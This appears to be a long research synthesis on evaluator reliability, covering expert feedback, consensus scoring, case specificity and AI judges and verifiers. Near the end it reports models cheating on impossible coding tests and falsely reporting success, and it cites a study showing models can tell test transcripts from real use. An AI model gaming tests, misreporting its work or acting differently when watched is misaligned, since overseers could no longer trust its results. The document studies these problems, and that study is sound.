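The same effect would make adjusted test results inaccurate for any human evaluator, because the usual adjustment for prevalence assumes that sensitivity stays the same as faults become rarer. If sensitivity instead falls from 88% to 70%, as in Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe's experiment, someone reading 1,000 items with 10 faulty ones will miss about three of them instead of about one. A tester can avoid this error by planting faults at the rate found in real work, but if that rate is 1%, an evaluator has to read 10,000 items to see 100 faults.

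## Judgement in fields with and without feedback

Radiologists who miss a cancer can usually find out within a year or two, but referees who recommend a flawed paper may never learn of the flaw. Psychologists who study expertise think that such feedback largely determines whether practice makes people better judges. Other people also need it to tell whether someone's judgement has improved.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

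Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied professionals, such as fire commanders, who make good decisions without comparing options. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, which are things the expert can notice that have a stable relationship to what happens later. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

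Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit seem to have had both valid cues and practice in using them. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers went through particular cases with them and identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers lack valid cues, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price. Firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding lack practice with that kind of fire.

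An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold, because it often depends on how well the evidence fits together rather than how good it is. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments barely predicted how candidates performed, but he continued to feel certain.

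In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) had already argued that competence depends on the task as well as the person. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary of the evidence Shanteau reviewed, livestock judges, astronomers, grain inspectors and mathematicians did well, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers and court judges did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors did some tasks well and others badly. Predictable outcomes, experience and good feedback helped to explain the difference. Shanteau added that experts do better with things that stay the same, such as a soil sample, than with things that change, such as a person's behaviour.

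Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind when the cases people learn from match the cases they later judge, apart from random error. He calls it wicked when the two differ systematically, for instance because some outcomes are missing or because the judge's own actions have changed them. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, describe a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was known for diagnosing typhoid before other signs appeared. The physician felt patients' tongues before each prediction, and the predictions always came true because the physician's hands were spreading the disease.

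These accounts agree about most professions but treat noise differently. For Kahneman and Klein, an environment with very weak cues can't produce skilled intuition. For Hogarth and colleagues, a noisy environment can still be kind, although predictions there may be worse than in some wicked environments. The distinction matters to anyone who plans to rely on experience, because more cases help people learn a noisy relationship but can make them surer of a false one in a wicked environment. The accounts also differ in that Shanteau's features belong mainly to the task, whereas a mismatch between learning and use can affect one person but not a colleague in the same job. For example, a hospital that tells its emergency doctors what happened to their patients gives them a kinder environment than one that does not.

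### Outcomes that an editor never sees

Missing outcomes can make poor judgement look good. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, restate their 1978 explanation of why people have so much confidence in unreliable judgements. People who select job applicants see how those they hire perform, but not how those they reject would have performed. The results they see depend partly on their judgement, but also on how many applicants were good, how many they selected, and how being selected affected the performance of those who got the job.

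Journal editors are in this position. In an invented example, two editors each accept 100 of 1,000 submissions, and a paper is good if it would attract many citations wherever it appeared. Half of the accepted papers that were not good also attract many citations, because they were published in one of these journals.

| | Editor A | Editor B |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers among the 1,000 submissions | 500 | 100 |
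| Good papers among the 100 accepted | 50 | 40 |
| Other accepted papers that get many citations | 25 | 30 |
| Success rate that the editor sees | 75% | 70% |
| Good papers among the 900 rejected | 450 (50%) | 60 (7%) |

Editor A has no skill, since drawing lots would also have produced about 50 good papers. Editor B found 40, when drawing lots would have produced about 10. Yet A sees the higher success rate, and neither editor sees the bottom row, which would reveal the difference between them. The success rate also depends on how many papers a journal accepts. If B's journal accepted 300, even an editor who picked out all 100 good papers would see a success rate of only 33%.

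An editor could follow rejected papers to the journals that eventually publish them, but those journals' prestige would affect how often the papers are cited. Accepting a few rejected papers at random would be a cleaner test, though it would mean publishing some bad ones. Einhorn and Hogarth describe the same dilemma for a waiter who gives the best service to customers who look like generous tippers. The waiter could test these predictions only by serving some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, and might lose tips.

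According to *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, Texas legislators forced a test of this kind in 1979 by making the University of Texas Medical School at Houston admit 50 more applicants. The school had initially rejected these applicants, largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews. DeVaul and colleagues later compared them with the students the school had chosen first and found no meaningful difference in performance. Without the new law, the interviewers would have seen only that the students they had picked were doing well.

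Referees get even less feedback than editors. They may learn the editor's decision and read the other referees' reports, so they can tell whether others agreed with them but not who was right.

### What experience teaches

Weather forecasters get about as much feedback as any profession. They predict rain every day and know within 24 hours whether they were right. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, cite a study in which it rained 90% of the time when forecasters had given a 90% chance of rain. But Kahneman and Klein note that forecasters do less well with hail than with ordinary rain and temperature.

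Lawyers also learn how their cases end, but more slowly. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American attorneys to state a minimum goal for a case awaiting trial and their chance of achieving it. The attorneys were overconfident overall, and the more experienced ones were no better calibrated. One likely reason is that each lawyer has few cases to learn from. A lawyer would need about 100 predictions made with 90% confidence to estimate, to within six percentage points, how often such predictions come true. At five a year, that would take 20 years.

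Doctors see many more cases, but experience does not reliably improve their work either. In 2005, Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai reviewed 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge and quality of care varied with years in practice. More experienced doctors did worse on every measure in 32 evaluations and better on every measure in only one. Most of the evaluations measured knowledge or use of recommended care, not what happened to patients. Many also compared older and younger doctors at a single point in time, so part of the difference may come from when the doctors trained.

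Either way, practice had not kept the older doctors up to date. Selective feedback may be part of the reason, because a doctor who prescribes an older treatment sees how the patient does on it but not how that patient would have done on a newer one. Emergency doctors often don't see even the later effects of the treatment they gave. Larrick and Feiler add that the patients who come back are not typical.

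Journal reviewers show a similar but slower decline. Callaham and McCulloch (2011) followed nearly 1,500 reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* over 14 years. Editors' ratings of their reviews fell by an average of about 0.04 points a year on a five-point scale. At that rate, a reviewer would take more than 17 years to drop by 0.7 points, the standard deviation of reviewers' average scores. The decline is too small to matter much to an editor choosing between two reviewers, but it doesn't support the idea that reviewers improve with practice. The ratings are editors' opinions, so shorter reviews or stricter editors could have caused some of the decline.

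Competition may not make up for missing feedback. *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting* argues that experience alone is unlikely to produce expert performance in many accounting tasks, and that competition can help only to a limited extent.

Forecasting contests avoid many of these problems because every question eventually resolves. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares professional forecasters with AI systems on the same questions. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which Metaculus published in December 2026, covers questions from May to August of that year. A team of ten professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it had been 20 points. Someone choosing between the two teams can therefore ignore their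 credentials and look at recent scores. The scores also show when an old comparison is out of date, which an editor relying on reviewers' reputations might not notice for years.

Feedback of this kind does not guarantee skill. In Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasts, highly educated specialists made long-term predictions no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein, who describe the study, conclude that large historical developments are too complex to forecast so far ahead. But Tetlock could discover the specialists' lack of skill only because he could check their forecasts against what happened.

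### Consensus instead of outcomes

Where researchers never learn the outcomes, they can't validate a credential by comparing its holders' results with other people's, as they did with medical examinations and deaths, and must rely on the opinions of other experts. Researchers in Klein's tradition also usually identify experts by asking colleagues, but Kahneman and Klein require evidence that the colleagues' consensus reflects real success. Firefighters can provide some, because they see how far a fire spread under one captain and can compare it with fires that others handled. Psychiatrists may have little such evidence, since they may never learn for certain whether a diagnosis was right.

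Known-answer tests have the same difficulty. Without an outcome, a proof or a planted error, a tester has to use consensus labels for the gold items. Every labeller may have worked carefully and still made the same error, which is a different problem from the careless mistakes that auditors find in AI benchmarks.

Suppose a test of 100 yes-or-no items is scored against the experts' consensus, which is right on 80 of them. An evaluator who shares all the experts' beliefs scores 100% but is right on only 80 items. A better evaluator gets 75 of those 80 items right and 15 of the other 20, for a true accuracy of 90%. The test marks those 15 correct answers as wrong and gives credit for the five mistakes that match the experts'. The better evaluator therefore scores 80%, and a tester who hired the top scorer would choose the less accurate one.

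Larrick and Feiler point out that doctors accepted bloodletting as an effective treatment for centuries, which was a mistake of this kind. A candidate who rejected bloodletting would have failed a licensing exam based on the consensus of that time. An AI model trained on consensus labels can likewise learn the labellers' shared mistakes, and a test built from the same labels will then count those mistakes as correct. In alignment research, such mistakes could last a long time, because some of the outcomes that would expose them are too dangerous to wait for.

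Some test designers defend consensus scoring in subjects that have no settled body of knowledge. *Consensus Based Measurement* (2005) discusses tests that ask people how they would handle a described situation, including tests of emotional intelligence. Scores based on experts' answers converged substantially with scores based on the test takers' own answers. The chapter concludes that testers can use the test takers' answers when they have none from experts. The convergence shows that the choice of group makes little difference to the scores, but not that either group is right. It also raises doubt about what the experts know that other people don't.

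Consensus can still be a good substitute when people know the subject and make different mistakes. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, tested it on two tasks with indisputable answers. Twenty students did hard sums in their heads, and 12 experienced golfers putted towards a target. On both tasks, participants' ranking by closeness to the group's average correlated highly with their ranking by accuracy. But people can make the same errors even in arithmetic. Many might round the numbers in a multiplication the same way, for example, and agree on a wrong answer.

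### Scoring evaluators without an answer key

Weiss and Shanteau proposed a measure that needs neither outcomes nor consensus. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, argue that good judges must do two things. They must discriminate, which means giving different verdicts on different cases, and they must be consistent, which means giving similar verdicts on similar cases. The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index combines these properties:

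CWS = discrimination / inconsistency.

To calculate the ratio of discrimination to inconsistency, a tester has an evaluator rate several cases at least twice. Discrimination is the variance between the cases' average ratings, multiplied by the number of ratings per case. Inconsistency is the average variance among repeated ratings of the same case. Evaluators can't earn a high score by giving every case the same rating, because those ratings would be perfectly consistent but wouldn't discriminate between cases.

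In the next example, three evaluators rate four papers twice on a scale from 1 to 10. Paper 1 is the worst and paper 4 the best, but the tester does not know this.

| Evaluator | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 | Paper 4 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 7, 6 | 9, 8 | 13.3 | 0.5 | 26.7 |
| B | 2, 6 | 7, 4 | 4, 8 | 9, 6 | 4.2 | 6.25 | 0.7 |
| C | 9, 8 | 7, 6 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 | 13.3 | 0.5 | 26.7 |

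The index correctly identifies B as unreliable. But it gives the same high score to A, who ranks the papers correctly, and C, who ranks them in exactly the wrong order. Weiss and Shanteau accept this limitation and say a high index is necessary for expertise but not sufficient. Larrick and Feiler make a similar point about astrologers, who can reason consistently about the stars without predicting anything correctly.

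In the experiments with students and golfers, the rankings by CWS and by accuracy correlated at 0.46 for mental arithmetic and 0.68 for putting. With so few participants, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 0 to 0.75 and 0.2 to 0.9. CWS seems to carry some information about accuracy, but consensus was the better substitute for it on these tasks.

Results are harder to interpret where nobody knows the answers. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in flying scenarios involving weather. The three groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly, and the scores were unrelated to flight experience. The index alone can't show whether it failed to measure the pilots' expertise or whether they had not learned from flying to judge these risks any better than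 geography students do.

Consistency is most valuable in evaluators who already have some skill. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores and applied it to new patients. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they used the same cues without the clinicians' day-to-day variation. If a clinician had weighed the cues backwards, the model would have been more consistently wrong.

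AI judges can be so consistent that the index becomes useless. A judge that always repeats its verdict has an inconsistency of zero, so any discrimination gives it an infinite score. Qwen 3 8B, the small judge that was reliable but often wrong, came close to this. A tester could make a high score harder to get by rewording a case between ratings, but someone would first have to decide which rewordings should not change the verdict, so the test would rely on human labels after all.

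## Does reliability carry over between tasks and fields?

People usually use a test score from one set of tasks to choose a judge for other tasks. Medical educators faced this problem in the 1970s, when researchers at Michigan State and McMaster universities observed doctors and students diagnosing simulated patients. The researchers hoped to find a way of reasoning that made experts good and that teachers could pass on. But students and experts reasoned in much the same way, forming a few hypotheses within minutes and then looking for evidence to test them.

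Norman (2005), in *Research in clinical reasoning*, explains that the experts simply had better hypotheses. Success on one problem also poorly predicted success on the next, with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka described this in 1978 and called it content specificity, though many researchers now call it case specificity. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, write that it holds even between cases in the same specialty. *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* found the same pattern among specialist anaesthetists handling simulated emergencies.

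### From a few long cases to many short ones

In the 1960s, examiners began testing clinical reasoning with patient management problems, which were long simulations of a single patient. If success varies widely from case to case, a candidate's result on a few long cases depends heavily on which cases come up. Examiners therefore moved to short cases with a few questions about the most important decisions. They also introduced the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates rotate through short stations with different patients and examiners.

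Generalizability theory shows how many tasks an examination needs. It estimates several sources of variation in scores at once, such as the candidate, the case and the examiner, while classical test theory handles one source of error at a time (*Clinical assessment of transthoracic echocardiography skills* gives a plain account of the difference). In the simplest version,

reliability = person variance / (person variance + person-by-task variance / number of tasks).

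Person variance measures how much candidates differ in their average performance over all the tasks examiners could have set. Person-by-task variance measures how much each candidate's results vary between tasks, including by luck, after allowing for some tasks being harder for everyone. If the two variances are 0.1 and 0.4, one task gives a reliability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. Sixteen tasks give 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4/16) = 0.8, which many examiners regard as the minimum.

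The reliability of a single task equals the expected correlation between two tasks, so a reliability of 0.2 is in the middle of the range of correlations that Norman gives. At a correlation of 0.3, examiners need 10 tasks to reach a reliability of 0.8, and at 0.1 they need 36. One examination for surgical trainees needed 38 stations, according to *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills*.

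Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*, collected reliability estimates for different kinds of examination:

| Examination | Reliability after 1 hour | After 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Long case with a real patient | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| OSCE | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Oral examination based on cases | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Patient management problems | 0.36 | 0.82 |
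| Short cases with written answers | 0.32 | 0.79 |

Each row comes from a single study, so small differences mean little. But every kind of examination becomes fairly reliable if it lasts long enough, including oral examinations, which examiners had considered too subjective. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth conclude that reliability depends on sampling enough cases and examiners, not on how standardised the examination is. In these figures, short written cases are no more reliable per hour than the long simulations they replaced. But the long simulations were also poor at telling experts from less experienced doctors.

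### Specific knowledge or measurement error

Scores on two cases can correlate weakly because candidates know about one disease and not the other, or because the marks contain random error. Kreiter and Bergus point out in *Case Specificity* that clinical skills are much harder to measure than the length of a thumb, and that psychologists have drawn conclusions about reasoning from what may be measurement error.

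Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006), in *How specific is case specificity?*, analysed three Canadian examinations, each with about 35 short cases, taken by a total of 6,342 graduating medical students. About 80% of the error variance came from differences between questions about the same case. If a student's marks depended mainly on knowing the disease, the answers about one patient would tend to be right or wrong together. Much of case specificity must therefore be either specific to individual questions or noise.

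There is also evidence of a more general ability. Wimmers, Splinter and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical competence*, concluded that students needed both general problem-solving ability and specific knowledge to do well in clinical examinations. *The reliability of long and short cases undertaken as practice* compared the practice cases of 59 Australasian candidates with their real examination. One long case had a reliability of 0.22 in practice and 0.36 in the examination, so by the Spearman–Brown formula two cases would have 0.36 and 0.53. If practice and examination measured exactly the same ability, the correlation between two practice cases and two examination cases should be √(0.36 × 0.53), or about 0.44, and it was 0.46. This small sample gives no sign that candidates' ability changed between the two settings.

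### Tasks from the same pool

A reliability of 0.8 applies only to tasks from the same pool as those in the test. Sixteen heart cases can show how well a doctor would do on other heart cases, but the formula doesn't extend to skin cases.

Suppose the person variance of 0.1 in one field consists of 0.04 for an ability that helps in every field and 0.06 for skill in that field alone. A test of sixteen tasks from the field still has a reliability of 0.8, but its correlation with candidates' true ability in another field is only 0.36. Adding more tasks from the first field cannot raise that correlation above 0.40. A test with one task from each of sixteen fields raises it to 0.48. A tester cannot estimate the split from scores in one field, so measuring how far a result carries over requires testing the same people in several fields.

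### AI judges on different datasets

Testing people in many fields is expensive, but an AI judge can work through dozens of datasets in a day. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, which they built from 20 datasets with human verdicts on more than 70,000 items. GPT-4o's kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.84 on a dataset about how well answers follow instructions and −0.24 on one about the safety of conversations. People also disagreed about the safety conversations, but human disagreement did not explain all the variation between datasets. The kappa of Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller open model, fell from 0.54 on the ordinary version of the instruction-following dataset to 0.06 on a version designed to mislead judges.

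Fifteen of the datasets in JUDGE-BENCH ask for ratings on a scale, and it scores judges on these by the correlation between their ratings and people's. For the six models that nearly always gave a usable answer, differences between datasets account for about 77% of the variation in these correlations, differences between judges for 9%, and the combination of judge and dataset for the other 13% or 14%.

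The generalizability formula also works with judges in place of candidates and datasets in place of tasks. The variance between judges is about 0.0043 and the judge-by-dataset variance is about 0.0063, so one dataset ranks the six judges with a reliability of 0.41, and six datasets would reach 0.8. Judges' rankings therefore seem to carry over better between datasets than doctors' rankings do between single cases, partly because each dataset averages over many items. But much of this reliability comes from including one weak model, Command R+. Without it, the reliability of one dataset falls to 0.26, and a tester would need 12 datasets to reach 0.8. Judges that are all fairly good are harder to rank, as are doctors who have all passed their examinations.

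*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) audited eight judges from two model families, with two other models for comparison. Three of its four datasets consist of pairs of answers. The fourth comes from *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of 54 AI judges, and uses three-level grades.

| Dataset | Best judge | Its accuracy | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 32 billion parameters |
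|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | GLM-5.1 | 90.0% | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| PandaLM | MiniMax-M2.7 | 85.7% | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | mimo-v2-pro | 74.2% | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Judge's Verdict | GLM-5.1 | 68.0% | 59.5% | 53.0% |

A Qwen3 model about 19 times larger than another scored much higher on LLMBar and somewhat higher on Chatbot Arena. It scored slightly lower on the other two sets, though the difference could be due to chance. A developer who had tested the upgrade only on LLMBar would have expected a large improvement everywhere.

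The reliability of AI safety judges also varies between tasks. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges on three safety datasets and found no significant correlation between their scores on different sets. Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the worst on requests in four languages but the best on English requests containing new slang. Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked first in Korean and seventh in Japanese. However, with 13 judges, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate one.

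### Choosing a judge for each item

If different judges are good at different things, a developer can try to send each item to the judges that suit it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, built such a system for summaries and for answers based on retrieved documents. For each of ten judges, they trained a program to predict from features of the text, such as length, readability and topic, whether the judge's score would be close to an expert's. The system then picked the judges most likely to be close on each item and averaged their scores, giving more weight to those it expected to be more reliable. Its scores matched experts' rankings better than any single judge or fixed panel did.

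This shows that a program can learn patterns in judges' mistakes, but not that the patterns hold in a new field. Li and colleagues pooled several datasets for each task and split the pool at random, so every dataset in the final test had also supplied training items. The program may have learned which judge does well on which dataset. Training it without one dataset and then testing it on that dataset would show whether it had learned anything more general.

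### The case for a general judging ability

Problem-solving seems to depend on a general ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models' results on ten benchmarks using factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying abilities that could explain many scores. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. If judging draws on the same ability, more capable models should be better judges in almost all tasks and fields.

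Some studies of AI judges suggest that reliability carries over between tasks. Alloula and colleagues found average correlations of 0.62 and 0.68 on two datasets between models' judging scores and their scores on tests of general and multilingual knowledge, leaving out the three models built only for safety. In Yang and colleagues' audit, judges with higher accuracy on LLMBar were also much less likely to change their verdict when the two answers swapped places. There is also some evidence that training in judging improves general ability. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) trained a basic model mainly to judge answers, and it then did about as well on general benchmarks as its developer's version trained to follow all kinds of instructions. But training on any careful step-by-step analysis might have had the same effect.

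For some purposes, the choice of judge hardly matters. *GIM* (2026) used five judges to score 53 AI systems. After a correction for each judge's leniency, any single judge reproduced the panel's ranking almost exactly, and no system moved more than three places. A developer who only wants to rank systems on that benchmark could therefore use one judge instead of five, though all five could share a bias.

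### Failures that averages hide

The case against relying on general ability is that a judge with a good average can fail badly on one kind of work. *BabelJudge* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B in several languages. The model's accuracy averaged 77%, but was 83.5% in Hindi and 66% in Swahili. In Swahili, it kept its verdict only 48% of the time when the answers swapped places. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of 16 mostly small judges were right on 92% to 97% of mathematics items but only 76% to 80% of common-sense items. The gap between mathematics and general subjects ranged from under 10% to nearly 40% across model families, so judges with good mathematics scores could have very different results elsewhere.

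Models are generally better judges of tasks they do well, but skill at a task is not a dependable guide to how well a model judges it either. Alloula and colleagues found that the model with the best score on a Korean knowledge test was the worst judge of safety in Korean. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had eight models sit the Thai bar examination and then grade essays from it. Their exam results did not predict how stable they were as judges, though that comparison rests on only 15 sets of human marks. In *Judge's Verdict*, Llama 3 70B, an older open model, matched people's scores slightly better than GPT-4.5 did (0.880 against 0.874), although at that level there was little room for a stronger model to do better.

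A judge can also follow a rule in one setting and ignore it in another. Alloula and colleagues gave judges an absurd definition under which only requests about ball sports were unsafe, and most applied it to requests about sports with over 95% accuracy. But when the researchers changed the definition of ordinary safety categories, average accuracy on the multilingual requests fell from 67% to 58% with one change and 54% with another. Relabelling the verdicts as "1" and "2" instead of "unsafe" and "safe" raised the 58% to 68%. The judges could evidently follow that rule, but the word "unsafe" seems to have led them to apply the standard they had learned in training. The effect was smaller on the other datasets, and sometimes absent.

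Both sides can be right, because a general ability can make one model better than another on most tasks while each still has particular weaknesses. The AI critics, for example, found many more citation errors in machine learning papers than in astrophysics papers. Someone choosing a judge for a wide range of work can rely more on a model's average score than someone who needs a judge only for Swahili.

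### Verifiers outside the subject they trained on

A verifier is a model that checks solutions. Developers often train verifiers on mathematics, where correct answers are plentiful, and then hope to use them elsewhere. One common type, the process reward model, scores each step of a solution. Developers use the scores to train another model or to choose among its answers.

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports how Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a verifier trained on mathematics, did on solutions in six subjects:

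| Subject | Accuracy on faulty solutions | Accuracy on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 45.5% | 71.1% |
| Chemistry | 26.8% | 75.1% |
| Physics | 24.4% | 71.8% |
| Medicine | 14.0% | 73.2% |
| Biology | 13.2% | 86.1% |
| Logic | 10.9% | 73.1% |

The verifier accepted correct solutions at least as often outside mathematics as within it, but it was far worse at finding errors. A developer who tested it only on correct solutions would have missed this. The verifier's skill at finding errors may not carry over from mathematics, or the errors in biology or logic may be harder to find. Testing a verifier trained on biology with the same solutions would help to distinguish these explanations.

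Transfer between closely related subjects looks better. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) found that verifiers trained on mathematics were about as helpful to models writing code as verifiers trained on code. *RL of Thoughts* (2025) reports that a mathematics verifier's scores were related to correctness on science and common-sense questions. This result is compatible with the table, because a verifier can give correct solutions somewhat higher scores on average and still miss most errors.

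How far a verifier's reliability carries over to new subjects may depend partly on what it learns to check. *ContextPRM* (2025) trained verifiers to assess whether each step follows coherently from the ones before it, instead of whether the step is correct, and reports strong results in subjects outside the training data. This approach should help catch faulty logic, but it can miss false facts in a coherent argument.

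*VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that learned to seek evidence before judging whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. It can use a second model to inspect the live system. On the desktop tasks it trained on, its agreement with the correct verdict rose from 74% without inspection to 82% with up to two rounds of inspection. In two environments it had not trained on, its two versions ranked first and second, ahead of GPT-5.4 with worked examples. The second model was adapted to each environment's controls, so only the verifier's decision about what to check had to transfer.

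Some judging criteria carry over between datasets better than others. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) compared AI judges with experts on three collections of professional conversations. Criteria that described observable behaviour, such as whether the conversation moved through all its phases, worked fairly consistently. Items copied from rating scales, such as one for empathy, were unstable. No single criterion had an average correlation above 0.39 with the experts' ratings, but a combination of criteria reached 0.52.

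### Leaving one field out

A leave-one-field-out test measures transfer directly. The tester sets aside one of several fields with known answers, uses the others to choose or train a judge, and then measures that judge on the field left out. The tester repeats this until each field has been left out once. *VersaPRM* (2025) tested mathematics verifiers on questions from 14 subjects, including law, history and biology, which is the kind of data this test needs.

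The 15 rating sets in JUDGE-BENCH allow a small test of whether reliability carries over, with datasets standing in for fields. Whichever set is left out, GPT-4o has the highest average on the other 14, so a tester would always choose it. It is the best of the six judges, or ties for best, on nine of the 15 sets and is within 0.02 of the best on five more. On the remaining set, which consists of summaries, it ranks fifth, with a correlation of 0.35 against 0.54 for the best judge. Choosing by average therefore usually works well on the rating sets, but it works less well on the sets that ask for categories. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B have the same average on the category sets, and on one set of conversations both have a kappa of 0.24 while another judge has 0.58.

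The averages are much worse at predicting how good the chosen judge will be. On one set of Chinese-to-English translations, GPT-4o's results elsewhere predict a correlation of 0.53, but the actual correlation is 0.17. A developer could pick nearly the best judge available and still have one that isn't good enough to use.

The result also depends on what counts as a field. Leaving out physics while keeping chemistry and mathematics is an easy test because the three share methods, so testers should also leave out whole groups of related subjects. A general-purpose model's original training probably covered every subject, so leaving a field out of the test data shows whether the tester can predict the model's performance there, but not whether the model can judge a subject missing from its training.

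Testing a judge in 14 fields also gives only 14 trials of whether its reliability carries over between fields. Even if it did well in all 14, and they were a random sample of the fields where people might use it, it could still fail in up to 19% of those fields (95% upper limit). The tested fields are not a random sample, because testers can include only those where somebody can check the work.

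## The argument from checkable to uncheckable cases

A judge that does well in every field where somebody can check its work may still fail where nobody can. People who trust it there rely, usually without saying so, on an argument with four premises:

1. Accuracy: the evaluator is accurate on checkable cases.
2. Resemblance: uncheckable cases resemble checkable ones in whatever drives the evaluator's accuracy.
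3. Same behaviour: the evaluator behaves the same when tested and when used.
4. No shaping: nobody has shaped the work to pass this evaluator.
5. So the evaluator is reliable on uncheckable cases.

A known-answer test supports the accuracy premise. The other three need separate evidence.

### What the test results alone permit

Suppose 60% of an evaluator's cases are uncheckable, and it is right on 90% of the checkable ones. Its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 36% (0.4 × 0.9), if it is wrong on every uncheckable case, to 96%, if it is right on all of them. In general, if *u* is the uncheckable share and *a* is the accuracy on checkable cases, overall accuracy lies between (1 − *u*)*a* and (1 − *u*)*a* + *u*.

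The distance between the two ends is always *u*, so a larger test can't reduce it. With 200 test items, the 90% figure has a margin of error of about four points, which moves each end by less than two points.

Few people would expect overall accuracy to be as low as 36%, but ruling that out requires an assumption about the uncheckable cases. If accuracy on those cases is between 70% and 90%, overall accuracy is between 78% and 90%. Someone who needs 80% overall accuracy has to believe that the evaluator is right on at least 73% of the uncheckable cases, and can be asked to justify that belief.

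The range from 36% to 96% applies to cases that no specialist could settle in time. If there are simply too many cases to check them all, specialists can still check a random sample.

### Resemblance

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, focus mainly on fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Developers may hope that a model trained on an easier task will also do well on one of these. In one of their examples, the fuzzy task is designing an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest, and the easier task is predicting the results of existing honesty tests. Both seem to require understanding what drives a model's behaviour. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, a model could predict their results perfectly and still design a bad experiment.

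Measuring how well the skill transfers requires scoring the harder task, but the easier task was used because the harder one is difficult to score. Anyone choosing an evaluator has the same problem.

Uncheckable cases can differ from checkable ones even if an evaluator judges every piece of evidence correctly, because the final judgement also depends on how the pieces relate. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest an AI model is not pursuing a hidden objective. Suppose the chance that it is pursuing one starts at 50%, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on one assumption about how models work. The assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and if it is false, the papers provide no evidence. The chance of a hidden objective is then about 5%, roughly 50 times higher. An evaluator with a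 perfect record on single papers could miss the shared assumption.

The work being judged may also change as tasks get harder. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests from 2026 in which models faced impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Both models have successors, but if the pattern persists, evaluators will see more work that looks finished but isn't, especially on the tasks that are hardest to check.

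Evaluators may do well on uncheckable cases, but their record on checkable ones is weak evidence that they do. Some people are more hopeful because models have become good at fuzzy tasks such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so the models had good feedback to learn from. They think progress could come from a theory of generalisation that predicts when skills transfer, or from better methods of scoring the hard tasks directly.

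### Same behaviour in tests and in use

People often behave differently when they know they are being tested, as the American medical laboratories did on declared and blind samples. AI models can often tell when they are being tested too. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 746 transcripts to 12 models, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which came from tests. The area under the curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

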